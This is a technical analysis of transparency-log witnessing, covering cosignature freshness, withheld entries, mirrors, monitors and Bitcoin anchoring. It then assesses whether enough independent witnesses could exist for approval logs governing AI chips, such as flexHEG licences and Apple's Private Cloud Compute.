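Timestamps limit this attack if the client requires recent cosignatures. Suppose seven of ten witnesses signed the public checkpoint of size 5 at noon, and at 1 p.m. the attacker wants seven cosignatures on the checkpoint of size 4. At least four witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness that has signed size 5 won't sign size 4 again, so the attack fails if at most three witnesses are dishonest. A client that accepts only cosignatures from the past hour is then at most about an hour behind the public log.

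The client needs a reliable clock to tell whether cosignatures are fresh. If the attacker can set the client's clock back to Monday, Monday's cosignatures will look fresh. A client can refuse to move its clock back past the latest cosignature it has seen, but this doesn't help if the attacker has shown it nothing since Monday. A client without a clock could send witnesses a random number to sign, but the current protocol doesn't support this.

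A client that is deliberately offline must either reject items whose cosignatures have expired or accept the risk that those items are out of date. It can't find out whether the log has grown or whether a monitor has since raised an alarm about the item it is about to install.

The client also can't tell from the timestamp when the log added an entry. Giulio wanted to reject items logged more than, say, 30 days after signing, but anyone can request a new proof with a later date. A proof from Friday shows only that the entry was in the log by Friday. To show that it wasn't there on Monday, someone would need a checkpoint cosigned on Monday that was too small to contain it. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires witnesses to keep only their latest checkpoint, so somebody else would have to archive the older ones.

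### Entries that nobody can read

A log can commit to an entry without showing it to anyone. In the four-entry example, the operator needs only the hash x to compute the root and the proofs witnesses require. It could put X in the one real log, get cosignatures from honest witnesses on abcx, and give X to the victim. When a monitor asks for the fourth entry, the server could return an error.

The draft for the certificates that DeBlasio presented considers a CA that withholds an entry while pretending to have an outage. Monitors can't read the entry, but they can tell from the tree's size that it exists. They also know its position, which determines the certificate's serial number, so browser makers can block the certificate and probably remove the CA. Blocking happens after the attack and protects only clients that receive updates. At first, monitors also can't distinguish the attack from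 an honest operator's disk failure.

Requiring a mirror's cosignature solves this problem before the client accepts anything. Under *tlog mirror*, the specification for mirrors, a mirror keeps new entries in a waiting area until it has added them to its public copy. The checkpoint it publishes describes only that copy. If the operator withholds X, the mirror can't add it, and an honest mirror won't cosign abcx. Möller suggests that a log's own signing device could also require mirror signatures before it signs a new checkpoint.

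But a mirror can fail after it signs, and monitors then lose access to any entries that no other mirror holds. The draft therefore recommends availability rules for mirrors and suggests using several mirrors. It also allows mirrors to delete entries some time after those entries expire. If that period were six months, someone who started monitoring a domain today might see only the past six months of its history.

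Even a complete mirror may not contain the software that monitors want to inspect, because a Sigsum entry contains a checksum rather than the software itself. The mirror preserves evidence that somebody signed an unknown file, which is enough to raise an alarm, but monitors need a copy from the victim or the signer to find out what the file does.

### Entries that nobody reads

If a harmful entry is in the public log and every mirror has a copy, the witnesses and mirrors have done their job. But the victim is not protected unless a monitor reads the entry and recognises it as harmful.

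For open-source software, much of this checking can be automatic. A message on the Sigsum mailing list outlines a monitor that

1. rebuilds each official release from source and records the checksums,
2. follows every log in the trust policy and selects the entries signed with the project's key,
3. verifies that the checkpoints have enough cosignatures,
4. alerts its operator to any checksum in the logs that it couldn't reproduce.

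An alert could mean that somebody used the key for a secret release, or only that the software didn't build identically, and a person has to find out which. The monitor would also miss harmful code in the official source, because it would still reproduce that release.

An attacker can also hide an entry in a log that monitors don't know about. In the certificate draft, each CA can have a numbered series of logs, so it can start a new one after a failure. A dishonest CA could put a false certificate in a log whose number it wouldn't normally reach for years. The draft recommends that browsers or cosigners accept only a limited range of numbers, so monitors know which logs to check.

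Clients could give monitors time to check an item by waiting, for example, a week after the log first includes it before using it. The timestamps in the original proof would show that the week had passed. The wait would also delay urgent fixes, and it wouldn't help if no monitor was watching or if the client couldn't receive a warning.

### A blockchain as the witness

Some designs replace named witnesses with a public blockchain, which many independent computers maintain. *Catena*, by Tomescu and Devadas, uses Bitcoin, whose network doesn't let anyone spend the same coins twice. Catena relies on this rule to stop a log from having two histories.

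The log operator begins with a small Bitcoin payment to itself, the genesis transaction. To publish a checkpoint, it makes another payment to itself that spends the coins from the previous payment and contains the checkpoint's hash. Publishing both abcd and abcx as the next checkpoint would mean spending those coins twice. The client knows the genesis transaction and follows the payments from there. For each one, it checks the operator's signature, the link to the previous payment and a proof that the payment is in a Bitcoin block. It then waits until at least six blocks confirm the payment, counting the block that contains it.

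The Bitcoin network has no fixed list of witnesses that a court could order to sign, and it holds no secret key that a thief could use to split the log. But the client has to wait about an hour, and the operator can publish only about once every ten minutes. In November 2016 each checkpoint cost 16,450 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin), or about 12 cents, so publishing at every opportunity cost less than $17.50 a day. At $100,000 per bitcoin, the same fee in satoshis would be $16.45 per checkpoint, or about $2,370 a day. Many logs could share the expense by combining their checkpoints under one hash.

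The client downloads an 80-byte header for every block instead of the whole blockchain. In 2016, the headers totaled about 35 megabytes and were growing by about 4 megabytes a year, while the whole blockchain was almost 90 gigabytes. The client also needs about 600 bytes for each checkpoint, but it can discard most of this data and keep less than 200 kilobytes. For a small device with a slow connection, downloading all the headers would be harder than storing what it keeps.

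Catena relies on miners, who compete to add blocks by solving difficult computing puzzles. An attacker would have to mine a false branch of the blockchain to deceive an isolated client. An attacker with 1% of the network's computing power would need about four days to mine six blocks. The client could notice that blocks were arriving far too slowly, but Tomescu and Devadas left this check for future work. The check again requires a reliable clock, and it is less useful for a client that often goes offline, because long gaps between blocks would then be normal.

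Bitcoin has also split by accident. During a split in March 2013, someone spent the same coins twice at an exchange, though they soon returned the money. In July 2015, several miners extended an invalid branch because they hadn't checked its blocks. Clients that download only headers are more exposed to such failures because they assume miners have checked the blocks.

Catena leaves most of the problems described earlier in this section unsolved. An attacker in the network path can hide new payments and keep the client on an old checkpoint. The blockchain stores only a hash, so the operator can withhold the entry behind it, and the blockchain does not screen out harmful entries. Somebody also has to install the correct genesis transaction. A thief who steals the operator's key can end the chain with an invalid payment, and every client then needs a new genesis transaction.

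Anchoring seems more useful as an addition to witnesses than as a replacement. A log could collect cosignatures for every checkpoint and put one checkpoint a day into the blockchain. The cosignatures would let clients accept new items at once, and monitors could compare their copy of the log with a public record that no witness owner could change. An attacker with enough witnesses could still deceive a client that never looked at the blockchain, but anyone who later obtained the victim's checkpoint could compare it with that record.

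## Would enough independent witnesses exist for AI hardware approval logs?

Nobody appears to run an approval log for AI hardware yet, so any estimate of how many witnesses one could attract is partly a guess. Existing proposals for such hardware do describe what the chips would check, who would sign approvals and what harm a refusal to sign could cause.

### Chips that accept only approved code

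The strictest proposal needs no approvals for individual programs. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that AI chips run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification. Checking such a proof is much easier than finding one, and the verifier for one proof language, MetaMath, has only 300 lines of code. An attacker would gain nothing from a secret approval, because the chip checks the proof itself. But somebody has to write the specification, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect people to change such rules over time, perhaps by vote. An attacker could then try to get a weaker specification to one data centre, so the specification would need to be logged.

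Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are closer to the approval-log scenario. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could, for example, block a training run above a certain size. Its firmware contains the rules, and it accepts new firmware only with the right signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives sample code for a rule that requires k of n signatures. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest requiring every member of a small group of major states to sign. The manufacturer would load these states' public keys when assembling the device.

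A flexHEG could also require an operating licence, a signed permission that expires after a set time. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable off switch, because a chip's owner can block a stop signal but can't forge a renewal. A single government could issue the licences, or each one could require signatures from a majority of governments.

| System | What the client accepts | Several signers? | Public log of approvals? | Outside witnesses? |
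|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | Software with a valid safety proof | Possibly a vote to change the rules | None apparent | None apparent |
| FlexHEG firmware | Rules signed by the required parties | Yes | None apparent | None apparent |
| Operating licences | A licence that hasn't expired | Optional | None apparent | None apparent |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Servers running publicly listed software | No | Yes | None known |

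Only the last of these is in use. *Can hardware save us from software* reports that FlexHEGs had received about $4 million in funding by November 2024, when their developers held a successful demonstration. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that building a version that works with leading AI chips might cost another $10 million to $100 million. The logs it describes mostly record what the chips compute. Its closest equivalent to comparing checkpoints is a comparison of the lists of public keys that chips use to recognise each other. Each party that monitors manufacturing would publish its own list, and outsiders could check that the lists agree.

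A log of approvals could help with two problems that the flexHEG proposals leave open. Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which a group of states agrees on stricter firmware, then one of them secretly signs an extension for the old version and keeps using it in its own data centres. The chips there can't detect that newer firmware exists. If chips accepted an extension only with proof that it had been logged, the other states would see the extension.

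The other problem is how a government can prove that it has not licensed a particular chip. It can easily prove that a licence exists by showing it, but proving that none exists would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key. With an approval log, the government could show that the log contains no licence for the chip, since an unlogged licence wouldn't work. This proof would be worthless if the log's operator could show the chip a different log.

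### Apple's log for its AI servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. When announcing the system in June 2024, Apple promised to publish the software for every production release and record it in an append-only log. Apple also said that its devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). In Apple's system the user's device checks the data centre, whereas in the approval-log scenario a chip in the data centre would check the authority.

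Apple writes the server software, runs the log and makes the devices that check it. If someone stole the log's key, or a government compelled Apple to use it, a server running unlisted software could in principle show a phone a false branch of the log that included that software. Researchers can use the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to list the releases and verify that the log is consistent. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can also review records on their own devices. These checks would expose a split view only if someone compared a victim's records with the public log.

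Apple's log probably had no witnesses in October 2024, since a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* asked Apple to add cosignatures. Apple doesn't appear to have announced any since. The tracking site ConductAtlas shows that Apple's security guide has an appendix on the log's protocol, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple plans to update the guide later in 2026. Apple does say that other companies' logs must not present conflicting views to different parties if they are to join its certificate programme.

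Private Cloud Compute also protects users by making it hard to target one person. An outside relay hides the user's network address, and the system picks servers at random. An attacker who wanted one user's data would therefore have to tamper with many servers and deceive many phones, which increases the chance that somebody notices. This defence wouldn't protect AI chips in a data centre whose location and owner are known.

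Apple's experience also shows the limits of recording software in a log. Dittmar and colleagues found that researchers can't rebuild the software from source code to confirm that it matches the published version. The published code checks the signature on one of the tokens users need for access, but the running servers accepted that token with its signature overwritten. A log of approved firmware could likewise be complete while the chips behaved differently from the published code.

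Outside organisations are already paid to do related work. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) shows that Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the system that prepares these servers, for the year to April 2026. Unlike witnessing, this was a review after the fact. Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres and still requires verifiable transparency, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, which also runs certificate logs, provides an independent check on the hardware for Google's confidential computing. DigiCert would be an obvious candidate to run a witness.

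### How AI chips differ from software users

The likely attacker is a state, which can give orders to several witnesses at once and try to hack those abroad. Witnesses therefore form a single bloc if one government or a group of close allies could order them to sign.

Chips may also be offline for security. FlexHEG licences could arrive by any channel, including a data diode, which lets data in but not out. A proof with cosignatures could arrive the same way. The chip would still have to check whether the proof was recent, using a secure clock or a counter of the cycles it has run. With a counter, the owner could leave chips switched off and save their permitted running time for later.

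Chips may stay in use for years, and some of the witnesses listed at the factory will probably shut down in that time. A firmware update could replace their keys, but whoever approves the update can then choose the witnesses. The keys and cosignatures need little storage. With the quantum-resistant scheme ML-DSA-44, twelve witness keys take about 16 kilobytes, and nine cosignatures take about 22 kilobytes.

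The biggest difference from software logs is that a refusal to sign can disable chips. When a log stalls, software users can keep running the old version, but a chip stops when its licence expires. If licences last three months and renewal dates are spread evenly, about a third of the chips will stop within a month of a stall. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could find a way around the limits on its own chips and then refuse to sign updates, which would disable everyone else's chips. A witness could do the same damage if the log couldn't reach a quorum without it.

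One remedy is a baseline ruleset, a restricted mode that chips enter when their permission expires. Chips in this mode could still run small or pre-approved tasks, so a stalled log would stop frontier AI research but leave some services running. Petrie and colleagues warn that flaws in this mode would be hard to fix, because nobody could reliably force owners to update it.

### Twelve witnesses in three or four blocs

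Suppose chips and monitors use the same list of 12 witnesses, four from each of three blocs. The log should withstand one dishonest bloc, A, whose witnesses will sign or refuse to sign whatever their government tells them to.

With a quorum of eight, bloc A can help the operator split the log by having its four witnesses sign both histories. The operator shows only the public history to bloc B and only the victim's to bloc C, so each history gets eight cosignatures. A quorum of nine prevents this, but A can then stop the log by refusing to sign, because B and C have only eight witnesses between them. Other quorums don't help, since a lower one would make the split easier and a higher one would make the log easier to stop.

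Adding witnesses to each bloc doesn't help. With 40 in each, the quorum would have to be at least 81 to prevent a split and at most 80 to survive a refusal.

Now suppose the 12 witnesses belong to four blocs of three, and one bloc is dishonest. With a quorum of eight, two histories need 16 cosignatures, so at least four witnesses must sign both. The dishonest bloc has only three, so it cannot create a split view alone. If it refuses to sign, the other nine witnesses can still meet a quorum of eight or nine.

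| | Quorum of 8 | Quorum of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest witnesses needed to split the log | 4 | 6 |
| Refusals needed to stop the log | 5 | 4 |
| Three blocs of four | One bloc can split the log | One bloc can stop the log |
| Four blocs of three | One bloc can do neither | One bloc can do neither |

With four blocs, a quorum of nine protects better against a split, which would take six dishonest witnesses, or two full blocs. A quorum of eight lets the log continue if one bloc refuses to sign and another witness is offline. The log would need seven equal blocs to withstand any two working together.

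Three blocs are enough if monitors only have to detect the split afterwards. Any quorum from five to eight then works, because bloc A can neither complete the victim's checkpoint alone nor stop the log. With a quorum of eight, the attack described above leaves the victim's history in the records of bloc C's four honest witnesses. Monitors with access to those records can find it there.

Detecting a secret approval afterward is too late if it was for firmware that destroys chips, but could be useful if it was for a training run that takes months, since other states might respond before the run finishes.

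In reality the blocs wouldn't be equal. With 12 witnesses, a log can prevent a split and survive a refusal only if no bloc has more than three. If seven of the willing organisations were in the United States and allied countries that would follow US orders, the trust policy would have to leave out four of them or give the seven no more than three votes in total.

### Who could run the witnesses?

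The table roughly assesses the main candidates. As far as is known, none has publicly offered to witness an approval log.

| Candidate | Motive | Competence | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Foreign buyers need to trust the chips | High | High, because they depend on export permission |
| Cloud companies | Their data centres stop if the log does | High | High, because they have government contracts and assets in many countries |
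| AI developers | They want proof that competitors follow the same rules | High | High, and they could profit from a secret exemption |
| National AI institutes | Checking AI safety is part of their job | Varies | Must usually obey their own government |
| Rival governments | They fear secret approvals for the other side | High | Low from abroad, but they may refuse to sign |
| Universities | Research and reputation | Good, though staff change often | Depends on the country and its funding |
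| Civil-society groups | Public mission | Varies | Low commercial pressure, but little money for a legal fight |

Chipmakers have the skills to run a witness but would add little independence, because they already make the device that checks the signatures. A dishonest chipmaker could build one that ignores the quorum rule. An AI institute in the same country as a chipmaker should share a vote with it.

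Rival governments have the strongest reason to refuse to sign a false checkpoint that would benefit their opponent, but they also have the most to gain from blocking a genuine one. They would therefore make good witnesses only if the log could continue when any one of them refused to sign.

Universities and civil-society groups would be most useful in countries outside the main rival blocs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a reason to join the agreement. The same states could form a fourth bloc of witnesses, perhaps with a university, a government agency and a nonprofit from three different countries. But if one major power could pressure all three, they would not really be a separate bloc.

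### How similar groups found their members

Three existing systems depend on a limited group of trusted people or organisations.

| | DNS root key ceremonies | Tor directory authorities | drand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 21 volunteers | About nine operators | About 20 organisations |
| Task | Unlock devices that sign for the top of the domain name system | Sign an hourly list of the network's computers | Jointly produce public random numbers |
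| Number required | Three of seven at either site | More than half | More than half |
| Recruitment | Public applications | Personal trust | Organisations that use or study the system |

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key for the DNS root in secure devices at two sites in the United States. Of the 21 volunteers who help to protect the key, 14 (seven per site) help to unlock the devices at regular ceremonies, and the other seven hold parts of a backup. The first volunteers included people from the United States, China and Russia, so citizens of rival states have been willing to share such a task. But ICANN owns the devices, and they are all in one country. When the pandemic prevented travel in April 2020, several volunteers sent ICANN's staff the keys to their safe-deposit boxes and watched the ceremony by video. Witnesses that sign remotely with their own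 keys wouldn't need to travel or hand over keys.

Tor hides who is visiting a website by sending traffic through volunteers' computers. Its directory authorities sign the list of those computers, and Tor's software includes the authorities' public keys, much as a chip might include witness keys. In January 2010, intruders broke into two of the seven authorities Tor had then, and the project replaced the keys in a software update, but an offline chip would be much harder to fix. After about 20 years, Tor has only about nine authorities, mostly in North America and Europe, because it chooses operators it knows well. With nine authorities and a quorum of five, one dishonest authority could in principle help create two valid lists.

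The randomness network drand began in the research group that developed CoSi. In 2019 five organisations, including Cloudflare, EPFL in Switzerland and the University of Chile, started running it together. Each member has a share of one signing key, and more than half the members must take part to produce a random number. They can admit new members without changing the public key by dividing the signing key again.

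That would be convenient for a chip whose keys are fixed at the factory. But former members would have to delete their old shares, because anyone holding a majority of them could still sign. The network's BLS signatures also wouldn't withstand a quantum computer.

These systems suggest that a dozen witnesses could realistically be found, even for little or no pay. They are weaker evidence about independence, because none is known to have faced a government that tried to compel a majority of its members. Drand members also could not sign a second history, since each round has only one valid signature.

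### Would rival states take part?

A government has little to lose by running a witness. The cost is low, and the witness sees only hashes, so governments don't have to show one another their approvals. They only have to agree that everyone should see the same list, even if they disagree about what the authority should approve.

Distrust between states can make the system safer, because an American witness is unlikely to help China hide an approval, and vice versa. Aarne and Petrie use the same idea in a design with two guarantee processors, one from each of two rival blocs. The chip locks if their outputs differ, so other countries can trust it as long as the two blocs don't collude. Large chip buyers could also demand a place on the witness list as a condition of accepting the hardware.

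There might not be enough independent witnesses. Today's production witnesses share one parent company, so nearly all the others still have to be recruited. It is also unclear which countries could make up four separate blocs. The United States and its closest allies might be one and China another. The European Union would count as a third only if its witnesses could resist American pressure in a crisis. A fourth would probably have to come from countries such as India, Brazil and Switzerland, which have no common government and might take different sides in a conflict.

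Major states may also reject any rule that lets the log continue without them. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to demand a veto over new rules, because the others could otherwise agree on rules that slow down its chips. If each major state insisted that its own witness sign, any one of them could stop the log.

States may not want a public log. An entry could reveal when a military data centre received a licence and how many chips it has. The log could contain only hashes, with the full approvals available to members of the agreement. But independent researchers could not then check what the authority had approved.

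Finding 12 capable witnesses seems achievable, but finding four blocs that wouldn't obey one another is much harder. A log that relied on later detection would need only three, so it is the more realistic design to start with.

### Dividing the approval key

States could also require several parties to sign each approval. The parties could sign separately or produce one signature together from shares of a key, as drand's members do. Separate signatures show who approved an item. The common joint schemes hide this, but with them the chip needs to store only one public key.

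Suppose the same 12 organisations approve items instead of witnessing a log. With three blocs of four and a quorum of five to eight, one dishonest bloc can neither approve anything alone nor block an approval that everyone else wants. Three blocs of approvers can therefore prevent one bloc from secretly approving an item, whereas three blocs of witnesses could only detect it. An honest witness will sign the victim's history if it sees that history first, but an honest approver signs only items it has read and accepted.

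| | Divided approval key | Log with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| What each participant must see | Every approval | Only checkpoints and proofs |
| What it must judge | Whether to allow the item | Whether the log only added entries |
| What a successful boycott stops | The disputed item | Every new approval in that log |
| What a secret deal between approvers can achieve | An approval nobody else sees | An approval in the public log, unless they can split it |

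Reading every approval takes time and gives rivals access to sensitive information. It also turns each approval into a negotiation, which could delay an urgent security fix. Dividing the signing key among approvers offers no protection if enough of them agree to a secret exemption, because a chip that checks only signatures will accept the exemption even if no one else has seen it.

Aarne and Petrie suggest another protection that would need no outside witnesses. Each approver's key could be kept in a secure device that numbers everything it signs and never uses the same number twice. If the public saw approvals 41 and 43 but not 42, they would know one was missing. But the state that owns the device could tamper with it, and an isolated chip couldn't check whether others had seen all the numbers.

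A chip could require both a divided key and a witnessed log, but the log would add little if the approvers and witnesses came from the same three blocs. With a quorum of eight for both, two blocs that agreed on a secret approval would have enough approvers to sign it and enough witnesses to hide it. Witnesses would add more protection if most of them came from countries and organisations that had no share in the approval key.
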